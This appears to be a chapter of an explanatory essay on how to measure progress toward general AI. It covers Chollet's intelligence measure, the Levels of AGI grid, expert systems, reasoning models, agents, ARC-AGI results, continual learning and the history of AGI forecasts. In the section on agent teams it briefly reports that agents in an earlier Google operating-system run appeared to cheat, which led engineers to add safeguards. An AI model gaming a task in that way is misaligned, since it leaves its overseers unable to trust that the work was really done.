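Legg and Hutter's formula scores an agent on what it achieves, regardless of how it became able to achieve it. Chollet thinks this misses the point, because developers can reach any level of skill at a given task by building in knowledge of it (which he calls priors) or supplying unlimited training data, without making the system any better at handling something new. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have used a general ability to learn. We can't infer the same about a chess program, because its designers may have done the learning. Chollet concludes that no single task demonstrates intelligence, unless the task is itself to acquire new skills across a broad range.

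A riddle in Deep Learning with Python, a textbook Chollet co-wrote, illustrates the difference. Alice has N brothers and M sisters. How many sisters does her brother have? The answer is M + 1, since Alice counts too. Language models of the time usually got it right with numbers common in online versions of the riddle, such as three brothers and two sisters, but soon failed with other numbers.

Chollet therefore defines intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency". Simplified a good deal, his formula is an average over many tasks of

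(skill reached × difficulty of generalizing) / (priors + experience)

Difficulty of generalizing means how different the task is from what the system has already encountered. The full version defines these quantities using Kolmogorov complexity, so nobody can calculate it exactly either. Chollet created the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) as a practical substitute. It is a set of puzzles meant to require only knowledge close to what people are born with.

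Chollet's measure and the ladder both concern new tasks, but the ladder counts the work left to the user, while his measure counts the relevant training the system needed. Suppose the store's manager compares GPT-3, which needs a dozen sorted letters in its prompt, with a small network that starts from nothing and needs 5,000 labelled letters to become equally accurate. GPT-3 is far ahead on the ladder because the manager has much less to do. On Chollet's measure, the small network may be ahead. Its 5,000 letters come to less than a million words, whereas GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion tokens, which must have included many complaints. The result is uncertain because only the training that helps with sorting counts against GPT-3, and nobody knows how much of it does. The manager has no reason to care about this result, but it matters to a researcher who wants to know whether GPT-3 could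 cope with a kind of task absent from its training text.

### Breadth and depth

*Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2024), by a Google DeepMind group that included Legg, separates performance from generality. It classifies systems in a grid by breadth, which is either narrow or general, and by performance, from level 0 to level 5. An "emerging" system at level 1 is equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person. A "competent" system at level 2 does at least as well as the median adult who has the skill, and an "expert" system at level 3 is in the top tenth. Level 4 requires the top hundredth, and level 5 requires outperforming everyone. The general column covers a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

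In September 2023, this grid ranked Siri, Apple's voice assistant, above ChatGPT on performance and below it on breadth. Siri did a limited set of things competently, and was the better choice for setting a kitchen timer. ChatGPT was competent at short essays and simple programs, but a general system's level is the minimum it reaches on most tasks, and ChatGPT was only "emerging" at most tasks, such as mathematics and getting facts right. The ladder ranks ChatGPT above Siri without qualification, because Apple's programmers had to add each new kind of request to Siri, while a ChatGPT user only had to type it.

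The grid also doesn't measure labour saved. Morris and colleagues put a compiler at level 0 in the narrow column, next to a calculator, because it only translates code, even though it saves programmers a lot of work. They put Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace where people do small jobs for pay, at level 0 in the other column. A customer there writes an instruction in English and gets a result, just as with InstructGPT. The two would therefore be on the same rung if the ladder counted only the customer's effort, so it makes sense only if it also counts the work of the people who do the jobs.

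In 2025, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues tried to express progress toward AGI as a percentage. They defined AGI as AI that can "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They used the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, the dominant theory of human cognitive abilities, to divide this into ten areas worth 10% each, including general knowledge, mathematics, reasoning and memory. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27%, and GPT-5 (2025) scored a little under 60%. Both scored zero for storing new long-term memories.

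A total of this kind lets strengths make up for gaps. A system that got six points out of ten in every area would score 60%, and so would one that got full marks in six areas and nothing in the other four, but they would be very different employees. If a system cannot store memories, its manager has to repeat the rule about sofas with every letter, and the ladder is meant to track this kind of repeated work. The percentage also depends on weighting every area equally. GPT-5 would look further from the goal if memory counted double, and nothing in the theory determines how much memory should count.

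### Are people general?

Both of these scales take humans as the standard of generality. Goldfeder and colleagues, including the deep-learning pioneer Yann LeCun, call the generality of human intelligence an illusion. They argue that people are good at what evolution made important for their survival and cannot see what they are bad at. Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the best chess player in history, is good at chess only compared with other humans, and a program that beats him easily is not very hard to write. Walking, which people find effortless, is hard for machines. Goldfeder and colleagues therefore want AI researchers to give up generality as a goal and aim for systems that adapt quickly.

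Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, have objected that the human brain is general in Turing's sense, because it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues doubt this, and argue that it would not matter even if it were true, because a real person has finite time, memory and attention and can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

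They are right on the first point, for the same reason that universality could not explain the ladder. If being universal in principle made a brain general, it would do the same for any stored-program computer with enough memory. But their appeal to the number of possible problems goes too far. There are 2^1,048,576 functions that turn twenty yes-or-no answers into one yes or no, a number with more than 315,000 digits. Nearly all of them are patternless lists that nobody could describe more briefly than by writing them out, and nobody has any use for them. Every finite machine can handle only a tiny fraction of these functions, so the argument cannot show that people are more specialized than anything else.

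The claim that people adapt well only to what they evolved for is easier to test, and reading is a difficult case for it. Antikythera's *Generality*, a chapter by the Google researcher Blaise Agüera y Arcas, describes a patch near the underside of the brain's left temporal lobe that turns visual input into words in people who can read. Writing is only a few thousand years old, and few people could read until a few generations ago, so reading is too recent for the patch to have evolved for it. Agüera y Arcas infers that ordinary cortex learned to do this by a generic procedure. Goldfeder and colleagues could answer that reading draws on vision and speech, which evolution did shape. Even so, reading is far from anything that helped people survive on the savannah, and hundreds of millions of children learn to do it.

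The ladder can be used without settling this dispute, because one method can be more general than another even if nothing is completely general. The dispute matters more for the top of the ladder, which the book defines by comparison with people. Goldfeder and colleagues point out that a definition based on what a system can do, such as OpenAI's, means testing the system against an ever-growing set of tasks. Under such a definition, the top of the ladder moves as new jobs appear.

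Human effort is one of many available scales, so choosing it needs some defence. Meaningness' *How should we evaluate progress in AI?* observes that AI has always borrowed its criteria of progress from at least six fields, including mathematics, engineering and design, and that these criteria have no common measure. Legg and Hutter's formula is a mathematical criterion, while effort per task is closer to those of engineering and design. Effort per task is also more practical than the alternatives because it applies to the whole history, back to machines that were not agents and learned nothing, and because the people who did the work often recorded how long it took.

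### Expert systems, the missing rung

Even if effort is the right measure, the methods that reduced it may not form a single ladder. Expert systems also reduced effort, but *AI Snake Oil* does not give them a rung.

An expert system applies rules that its builders have obtained from a specialist. MYCIN, which researchers at Stanford University developed in the 1970s to identify bacterial infections, had several hundred, each stating that certain findings were evidence for a certain conclusion. A separate program, the inference engine, chose which rules to apply. Such an engine can work forward from known facts to whatever follows from them, or backward from a possible conclusion to the facts that would support it. Rules also carried degrees of certainty. If two rules supported the same conclusion with certainties a and b, MYCIN combined them as

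a + b(1 − a)

The store could have used this on the letter about the missing sofa. Suppose "paid" is evidence for billing with certainty 0.4, while "never came" and a missed delivery date are evidence for deliveries with certainties 0.6 and 0.5. Deliveries then gets 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8, which is higher than billing's 0.4, so the letter goes to deliveries. The keyword program of rung 2 could not weigh departments against each other this way.

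The Stanford group then took the medical rules out of MYCIN and kept the rest as EMYCIN, so that other people could add rules about something else. With this kind of software, called an expert-system "shell", whoever set up a new task still had to supply the rules but no longer had to program the order in which the computer should consider them. They didn't need thousands of labelled examples either. By the ladder's own measure, shells belong somewhere above the stored-program computer.

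At the time, many people expected this path to lead much higher. Chollet recalls that early AI researchers widely believed they would solve intelligence by encoding human skills as formal rules and human knowledge in databases. Even John McCarthy, who unlike most of his colleagues cared about generality, thought the key to it was better knowledge bases. Until the mid-1980s, AI textbooks often did not mention learning at all. Companies used expert systems in fields from medicine to logistics, as Shadbolt recounts, and Japanese, European and American funding agencies invested heavily in the hope of a new knowledge-based economy. Someone drawing the ladder in 1985 could reasonably have put expert system shells on the top rung and an enormous knowledge base on the next one. The perceptron might have appeared as a side branch that Minsky and Papert had shown to be a dead end.

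Developers had to get the rules from experts more or less one at a time. Experts often could not say how they reached a judgement, and a new rule could interfere with old ones, so large systems needed a permanent staff to maintain them. A shell made it easier to start on a new task, but the work required rose steeply with the size of the task.

Narayanan and Kapoor drew their ladder when they already knew which methods had succeeded. Expert systems would count as a rung if judged by effort per task, but they are excluded because no later rung builds on them. Nobody can tell whether later rungs will build on a method while it is still new. In *The Fine Print on AI*, a review of the book, Madhavan (2025) writes that researchers in every wave of AI have believed that their own paradigm could lead to advanced AI. Madhavan also places pretrained and instruction-tuned models on the "middle rungs"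 while saying that the number of rungs is unknown. This is inconsistent, but the mistake is easy to make because people tend to picture a ladder with a top at a definite height.

### A ladder or a tree?

A branching tree would show several things that the ladder hides, including abilities lost along the way. A doctor could ask MYCIN how it had reached a conclusion and see the rules behind it, but AlexNet's weights provide no such explanation. Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, argue that the concentration on ever-larger deep learning models has made great achievements possible but has also made it harder to overcome AI's old weakness in explaining its conclusions. They trace this concentration to benchmarking, which compares methods by their scores on shared test data. If they are right, deep learning came to dominate partly because benchmarking suited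 it, and the field might have developed differently if it had insisted on explanations.

A tree would also show that abandoned branches can come back. Neural networks attracted little interest for years after 1969, and someone drawing a ladder in 1975 would have had no reason to include them. Other branches later rejoined the main line, so the history is, strictly speaking, a network rather than a tree. GPT-3's task of predicting the next word comes from statistical models that speech-recognition researchers had used for decades and that have no rung on the ladder. AlphaZero combines a deep network with search through possible moves, a technique chess programs had used since the 1950s.

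The best defence of the simpler picture is that the later rungs depend on the earlier ones. InstructGPT would not exist if any of the lower rungs were missing, but it would probably be much the same without expert systems. Even if the history of AI branches like a tree, only one path leads from a given twig back to the trunk, and the ladder traces that path for the language model. People with other schemes have also noticed the ladder's main breaks. *The Paradigm Shifts in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) credits pretrained models with turning AI from an application into a general-purpose technology that people can configure for specific uses, which is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's reason for giving them a rung.

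Leaving expert systems off the ladder does not weaken the claim that generality comes in degrees, since an extra rung between written programs and machine learning would make the rise more gradual. The omission matters a good deal, however, for judging how far the present path will lead. Expert systems are the clearest case of a method that reduced the work needed for new tasks, attracted money and confidence from three continents, and then stopped leading to more general systems. A ladder without them shows no such dead end, because every step before the last was followed by another.

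The last rung is therefore always provisional. The stored-program computer's place is secure because of what people have since built on it. Expert-system shells looked just as secure in 1985, before their successors appeared. Instruction-tuned models also had no successors yet in 2024, and their place depends on what developers have built on them since.

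## What has followed instruction tuning, and is it a new rung?

After the book came out, AI developers turned instruction-tuned models into reasoning models, built agents by giving those models tools, and combined agents into teams. Many are also working on continual learning, in which a system keeps learning after deployment. By the book's measure of generality, each of these methods is a new rung if it removes some kind of human work that every new task used to need. If it only gives better results for the same instruction, it is an improvement on rung 6.

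### Reasoning models

OpenAI released o1, the first widely used reasoning model, in September 2024, the same month as *AI Snake Oil*. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Its developers train it by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as a calculation with a known result or code that has to pass a set of tests. The model makes several attempts at each problem, and the program gives every attempt a score r, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. In its simplest form, the rule for adjusting the weights is

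w ← w + η Σ (rᵢ − r̄) ∂ log p(aᵢ)/∂w, summed over the attempts

Here p(aᵢ) is the probability that the model gave to attempt aᵢ, and r̄ is the average score. If two attempts out of eight are right, the average is 0.25. The rule makes the two right attempts more likely, each with a factor of 0.75, and the six wrong ones less likely, each with a factor of −0.25. Nobody has to mark the individual steps, because over many problems the steps that tend to lead to right answers become more likely. If all eight attempts fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing, so developers have to find hard problems that the model can sometimes solve.

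This saved developers a good deal of labour, since a program now did some of the judging that contractors had done for InstructGPT. It saved users less. With reasoning models, they no longer had to prompt a model to work step by step, which had sometimes helped greatly. Takeshi Kojima and colleagues found in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (2022) that adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt raised an InstructGPT model's accuracy on one set of arithmetic problems from 17.7% to 78.7%. The department store's manager still has to write the same sentence about billing, deliveries and repairs, but the model now sorts more of the difficult letters correctly.

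The largest gains have come in mathematics. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and reported in *GPT-6 Astra* that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems with checkable answers. A month later OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. The company had given this model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, and the manuscripts solved or made progress on 372 of them, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026). OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. In November the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859.

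The October release is more useful here because it shows how much work a new task takes. Moving on to the next problem took one more prompt. The model made no reported progress on about nine in ten problems, but mathematicians had got stuck on these too. Most of the remaining human work consists of choosing the 4,000 problems and checking the results. About 45% of the papers came with code that lets a computer check the proof, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026), which leaves more than half for human readers to check.

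None of this is a new rung if the test is read literally. A mathematician could have pasted an open problem into InstructGPT in 2022 with as little effort as today, but the answer would have been worthless. If the answer has to be a correct proof, however, the work required has fallen from months or years of a specialist's time to a prompt and some checking. The blogger Scott Alexander does count the step. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, on Astral Codex Ten, his list of landmark discoveries goes directly from the chatbots of 2022 to "Chain of thought / test-time compute" in 2024.

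Whether or not the advances since instruction tuning count as a new rung, performance rose greatly between 2022 and 2026 while instructions got no shorter. The number of rungs is therefore a poor guide to the distance from AGI.

### Agents and teams of agents

A language model can only produce text. To use a tool, it writes an agreed keyword, such as "use-search", and a query. A program around the model, called a harness or scaffold, runs the search and adds the results to the input of the model, which then continues. GPT-4 could already do this in 2023, but it relied only on a description of the tools. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train o3, its April 2025 reasoning model, to search and use other tools while reasoning. In *AGI is not a milestone* (AI as Normal Technology, May 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor call this o3's key innovation and describe the model as "much more like an 'agent'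 than a chatbot".

Some commentators were then calling o3 a kind of AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that this "isn't crazy", but that it reveals more about AGI than about o3. Many definitions of AGI require only that a system outperform people at a wide range of tasks. They imagined a future system built exactly like o3 but much more competent, one that always finds the right web page and can run any code it needs. Building it would take engineering and more training but no scientific breakthrough, and it would arguably satisfy some of the definitions. It would play chess better than any human by downloading and running a chess engine, even though language models themselves were mediocre at chess.

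That example makes a good case for treating agents as a new rung. With InstructGPT, a user could get bad chess by writing one sentence, but excellent chess still took years of programming. An agent can play excellent chess from a one-sentence request because it can fetch and use chess software that programmers on rung 2 have already written.

The store gains something similar. InstructGPT could name the right department, but for every new procedure a programmer still had to write software that took its answer, looked up the order and notified the warehouse. An agent can work out the procedure itself. It reads the letter about the sofa, finds the order, sees that the van never left, books another delivery and writes to the customer. Someone has to connect the agent to the store's systems, but the same connections serve many procedures, as ENIAC's permanent wiring did.

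Whether this work has really gone depends on how far the store can trust the agent. Narayanan discussed this question in a July 2026 keynote to machine-learning researchers, which he published as AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026). He pointed out that an agent with 70% accuracy may handle 70% of tasks correctly every time, in which case a business can hand over those tasks. Or it may fail unpredictably 30% of the time on any task, so somebody has to check everything. His team tested models that three leading companies had released over about two years. Accuracy rose sharply during that time, but reliability, which the team measured separately, rose by only five or ten percentage points.

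Narayanan concluded that, for now, agents can have only two of three properties: being general-purpose, working unsupervised, and doing jobs where mistakes are serious. If he is right, agents are already a rung for work where a mistake does little harm, like a misrouted letter, but not yet for work where it does more, like a refund to the wrong customer.

Teams of agents might also remove the work of dividing a large project into parts. In May 2026, Google reported that a few dozen agents working together had built an entire operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. Narayanan, Kapoor and three colleagues pointed out in *AI as Normal Technology* that, by Google's own account, the prompt "ended up being many thousands of lines" long. Google's engineers had also given the agents specialized roles. After an earlier run in which the agents appeared to cheat, the engineers added safeguards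 and ran the task again. Small operating systems are a common exercise for computer science students, so the agents may have relied on code they had seen before. Nobody outside Google can check, because the company did not release the prompt, the code or the logs.

A prompt of several thousand lines is a specification, and writing one is skilled work, so Google's experiment shows agents taking over the programming but not the planning. This fits Narayanan's keynote, which divides software engineering into deciding what to build, building it and delivering it. Agents shorten the building, which he puts at perhaps a third of the work. Still, he and his colleagues count the experiment as part of the "mounting evidence" that teams of agents can work on certain tasks for very long periods without getting stuck. A team of agents may replace a group of programmers on a task already specified in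 detail. Dividing up the project saves work, but it looks more like an extension of what a single agent does than a separate rung.

### Chollet's missing rungs

Others had been looking for the next rungs before the book came out. In *The missing rungs on the ladder to general AI*, a talk at a computer vision conference, Chollet (2023) listed failures of language models. They made things up, and a change of names or wording that no person would notice could make them fail. GPT-4 multiplied three-digit numbers correctly only 59% of the time. The models also failed at trivial problems that were unfamiliar. Chollet hypothesized that a model's performance depends only on how familiar a task is, not on how complex it is.

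Chollet's ladder ranks knowledge by how widely it applies, in line with his definition of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills, so its rungs differ from Narayanan and Kapoor's. In the talk, he illustrated his rungs with addition. The lowest is isolated facts, such as 2 + 2 = 4. The second is organized knowledge, such as a table of what 2 plus each number makes, which may contain mistakes. The third is a general procedure for addition, which works for numbers nobody has tried before. The fourth is the ability to produce such a procedure for a new problem from examples, and the highest, which he equates with AGI, is the ability to do so from very few examples. He placed language models low on this ladder and saw a "massive jump" between fetching a stored program and writing one.

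To make the jump, Chollet proposed combining deep learning with program search, in which a computer tries combinations of simple operations until one fits all the examples. The number of combinations grows quickly with each added operation. J. S. Wind won a contest on Chollet's ARC puzzles by trying every combination of up to four operations from a list of 142, which solved 20.6% of the test tasks. There are more than 400 million sequences of four operations, and adding a fifth multiplies that number by 142. Chollet wanted a neural network to predict which branches of the search were worth trying.

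### The ARC-AGI scores

Results on two later versions of Chollet's puzzles show what became of his list. In ARC-AGI-2, the solver sees a few pairs of "before" and "after" coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The rules are unfamiliar, but ordinary people can work them out. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the organizers tried each task on two to ten untrained members of the public and kept it only if at least two solved it. In May 2025, Chollet and colleagues reported in *ARC-AGI-2* that OpenAI's o3 scored 3%. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8%, according to the ARC Prize figures that Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

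ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, consists of turn-based games without instructions. The player must work out what the controls do, how the game reacts and what counts as winning, then plan how to win. The score depends partly on how many actions the player needs compared with humans. Humans can solve all of the games, but the best models at launch scored under 1%.

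| System | Date | Standard set-up | Adapted set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best models at launch | March 2026 | under 1% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 79% | – |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, gives a slightly higher figure for Fable, 81.2%, from the results that the foundation published on 4 December.

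The two set-ups differ in what the model can remember. As ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains, a model on the standard set-up carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted set-up also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses the conversation when it grows long. OpenAI had come across the same effect in July. It was puzzled that GPT-5.6 did badly at simple two-dimensional games even though it had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, an old problem about networks. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traces the low scores to the absence of these two features from the official set-up.

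ARC Prize's figures for GPT-6 Astra show how much this matters. At its "low" reasoning effort setting, the model scored 17.5% on the standard set-up and 98.0% on the adapted one. The weights were identical, so the difference must come from the software around the model. Which score is more relevant depends on the purpose. The standard set-up allows a fair comparison between companies, and ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to manage with it. But a business that buys an agent will use whatever memory features the seller provides, and the developer adds those once so that users don't have to add them each time.

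ARC Prize had expected people to keep winning in fewer moves than AI systems, even after the systems could win. It tested about 500 members of the public and took the median number of actions among those who completed each level. On the adapted set-up, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than that median on 96% of levels. It kept track of the games in its own shorthand, with entries such as "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west". When ARC Prize also let it run code, it wrote small programs for each game. For a maze with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes, then added one for combat and another to predict where the patrols would go.

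Astra builds a working model of an unfamiliar game while playing it, which is close to what Chollet said was missing. The performance of current systems therefore doesn't depend only on familiarity, at least in closed puzzles. His proposed merger has also come about in a way, though the neural network now writes the programs itself, without anyone having to supply a list of 142 operations. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who has long argued that AI needs explicit symbols and rules as well as neural networks, called the result "*extraordinarily* vindicating". Marcus (2026) adds in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* that nobody knows how robust the ability is, and he expects plenty of trouble with open-ended tasks in the real world.

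Counting moves is not enough to place a system at the top of Chollet's ladder, because it measures how much experience of a game the player needs but leaves out everything the model learned in training, which Chollet's definition also counts. Faisal mentions a model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, that scored 35.69% on ARC-AGI-2's public leaderboard. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) reports 87.22% on the same leaderboard for a system built on a language model with 176 billion parameters, more than 2,000 times as many. It is far from obvious that the larger system is more intelligent by Chollet's definition.

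Unreliability, the first item on the 2023 list, also persists. Narayanan's measurements show reliability improving slowly, and TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported both the perfect score and users' complaints about failures. ARC Prize does not call Astra AGI. The games in its test have fixed rules and definite goals, and the organization is preparing a fourth test for early 2027 that will require new ideas.

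The most interesting feature of ARC-AGI-3 for Narayanan and Kapoor's ladder is that nobody tells the player what to do. On rung 6, a user still had to describe the task in a sentence. An agent that could infer the goal would remove that step, which would certainly be a new rung. But a game has a goal because its designers put one there, and it shows the player when a level is complete. An agent working for a store gets no such signal. If a customer never writes again, the agent cannot tell whether she is satisfied or has gone to a competitor.

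### Continual learning

The manager's rules about sofas and gift vouchers are the clearest example of work that instruction tuning did not remove. A new employee would learn them from a few corrections. If developers can build a system that does the same, it would remove the need to foresee special cases and write them down, so continual learning would easily pass the test.

Narayanan and Kapoor considered learning on the fly the main thing o3 lacked, and they called it "an open research problem". Even their improved version of o3 could not gain new skills from experience without an update to its training. They gave the example of a user who guides the system through a coding task with a software library released after its training. The system may eventually succeed, but its weights stay the same, so the next user has to give it the same help.

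An agent can also learn without any change to its weights, by keeping notes. The CLE Team's *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) describes both kinds of learning with one equation:

(θ′, s′) = U(θ, s, e)

θ stands for the model's weights, s for what the agent has saved outside them, such as memories and reusable procedures, and e for new experience. U is the learning method, which turns the old θ and s into new ones. In today's agents, only s usually changes after release. Developers have good reason to be careful with θ, because training a neural network on one thing after another can overwrite what it learned earlier. Researchers demonstrated this problem, known as catastrophic forgetting, in 1989.

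Agents can achieve a lot within a single game just by keeping notes. Frieder's agents played ARC-AGI-3 without training on the test games. They wrote down the rules they had confirmed, the guesses they had ruled out and scripts they might need again, and scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard with an open model on one graphics card. Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 claim therefore still holds for weights, but it is too strong if saved notes count as learning. A firm can share its notes among all its employees, so the second user doesn't have to give an agent the same help as the first.

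Learning over the course of a job has proved harder. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, gave agents sequences of related tasks in six fields. In one of them, the agent answers 40 questions about a database with confusing labels. Some prices are in cents and others in dollars, for example, and halfway through the tables get new names. An agent that remembers what it has found out needs fewer queries for the later questions. To separate learning from ability, the researchers ran every system twice, once with its history and once starting afresh for each question, and calculated

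gain = (score with history − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

If an agent scores 40 out of 100 without its history and 55 with it, it has gained 15 of the 60 points available, or 25%. The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its whole history left in its input, had a gain of 25.4%. When it had to keep a notepad instead, its gain was 18.2%. A more elaborate memory system called ACE had a gain of 8.6% with GPT-5.4 and cost twice as much to run as the best system. Agents often stuck with early mistakes even after feedback had shown them to be wrong.

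The *Continual Learning Exam*, from October 2026, is closer to office work. Its 120 tasks come from 89 occupations. Each task has five assignments in a row, and an agent must pass one to reach the next. The best system, Anthropic's Claude Code with the model Opus 5, passed 47.7% of the assignments and completed all five in 23.3% of the tasks. The pass rate reflects ability as well as learning, since an agent may fail an assignment because it is hard, not because the agent forgot something. Asawa and colleagues' measure of gain avoids that problem, but the newest model they tested dates from April 2026, and they did not test any method that updates the weights. Neither study included Astra or Fable 5.2, so the best current systems may score higher.

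Experts disagreed in 2025 about how long continual learning would take to solve. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called the lack of it a "huge huge problem" that would last for years, and that Ilya Sutskever, a co-creator of AlexNet, agreed. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that it would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026. With a few weeks of 2026 left, the published tests do not support his prediction, though they do not cover what the laboratories have yet to release.

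Part of the disagreement is about whether models need to learn in their weights at all. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* sets out the case that they do not. Large inputs, good retrieval and ever more capable models might do everything that human memory does, just as aeroplanes fly without flapping their wings. But a model's input has limited space for notes, and the agent has to find the right note when it needs it. Narayanan raises another difficulty in his keynote. People who sleep on a problem come back with a better way of thinking about it, but he found that research on continual learning mostly tries to prevent forgetting and pays little attention to this kind of improvement.

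The store can get some of the benefit now by having its agent save every clerk's correction to a file and check the file before answering each letter. Clerks then don't have to make the same correction twice. But someone has to review the file from time to time, because many of the notes will be wrong once the store changes its delivery firm.

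## Does the ladder show that the arrival of AGI cannot be predicted?

Forecasters extrapolate from what they can already see, but each new rung of the ladder has brought a change of method. At rung 2, further progress seemed to depend on more and better rules. In 1985 it seemed to depend on larger knowledge bases, and in 2012 on more labelled data. Each time, many researchers thought their own method would go most of the way to the top. Anyone able to describe the next method well enough to predict when it would arrive would already have been close to inventing it. The philosopher Karl Popper argued more generally in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) that the growth of knowledge changes the course of history, and that nobody can know in advance what people will discover later.

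### Forecasts that came too early

In August 1955 John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon sought funding for a summer meeting at Dartmouth College in 1956, in a proposal that gave artificial intelligence its name. They wanted ten men to spend two months on how to make machines use language, form concepts, solve problems then reserved for humans, and improve themselves. They thought that "a significant advance can be made in one or more of these problems" in that time. They badly underestimated the problems, though they did not promise thinking machines within a summer, as later writers often say they did.

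Others made stronger predictions. Herbert Simon, who attended the meeting, wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be capable of "any work a man can do". In November 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as predicting a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being "in from three to eight years". Minsky later insisted that the magazine had misquoted him. Brad Darrach, who wrote the article, had also asked other researchers, many of whom found this timetable wishful and suggested fifteen years. Even their estimate pointed to 1985, long before AlexNet, GPT-3 and InstructGPT.

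People may remember these forecasts because they failed, so a larger sample is more informative. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 257 predictions about AI in *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012). Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI, and more than a third of the dates were about 15 to 25 years after the forecast. In 2016, Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, found that a spreadsheet error had produced another result in the paper, that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts. The public data did not record who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction.

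Another problem with using this record against forecasters is that, until AGI exists, a forecast of its date can be shown wrong only if it was too early. A 1970 forecast that AGI would take 200 years may be badly wrong, but nobody can show it yet. The failed forecasts would therefore look too optimistic even if forecasters had been equally likely to err in either direction. We can find forecasts that were too late only for things AI has already done.

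### Forecasts that came too late

In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who had written one of the best Go programs, guessed that a program might need another ten years to beat a top professional without a handicap. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol less than two years later.

The case of mathematics is better documented. MATH, a set of 12,500 problems from school competitions, came out in March 2021, when the best language models solved about 7% of them. That August one of its creators, Jacob Steinhardt of the University of California, Berkeley, paid professional forecasters to predict the best score in later years. They expected 12.7% by June 2022 and about 50% by June 2025, and Steinhardt found even this surprisingly bold. Google's Minerva scored 50.3% in June 2022, so progress that the forecasters expected to take nearly four years took less than one. The same forecasters were too optimistic about another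 benchmark, which tested whether image classifiers could resist deliberate tampering.

In April 2025 one sceptic declared that AGI would not exist on 1 January 2030 and would still not be imminent then. The sceptic's first reason was that leading models did badly on the ARC-AGI puzzles, with most scoring about 0% on the second version. Nineteen months later GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8%. The sceptic had also said that even a perfect score would not demonstrate AGI, because the puzzles were meant as a low bar. That is reasonable, and the forecast for 2030 may still turn out right. But the low scores showed only how capable models were in 2025, not how fast they would improve.

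The record supports Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint that AI researchers have been "terrible" at predicting their field, but it does not show that advances usually arrive later than forecast.

### How well present methods will perform

A forecast of AGI combines several questions: how much better present methods will get, when the next rung will arrive, and how many rungs remain. They are not equally hard. The best evidence that people can predict performance within a rung comes from scaling laws, which relate a model's error to its size and the amount of text in its training. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and fitted the formula

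L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L, which training minimizes, is the average penalty for error in predicting the next token. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens of training text. The other letters are constants, which the team estimated as E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. The two fractions are power laws, so equal proportional increases in size or text bring smaller and smaller gains. Halving the last term takes about twelve times as much text. E is the penalty that would remain however large the model and its training set, because people's next words are partly unpredictable.

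DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens of text, for which the formula gives L = 1.99. For a smaller model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives a lower loss, L = 1.94, with roughly the same computing power. Hoffmann and colleagues built this model, called Chinchilla, and it beat Gopher on almost every test. A year later OpenAI reported that it had predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power.

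However, a drop from 1.99 to 1.94 doesn't show what the model will be able to do. Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, whereas Steinhardt's forecasters had expected the best score in June 2022 to be 57.1%. Kapoor and Narayanan argue in *AI scaling myths* that scaling laws describe how well a model predicts text, while users care about abilities, which follow no comparable law.

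### METR's time horizon

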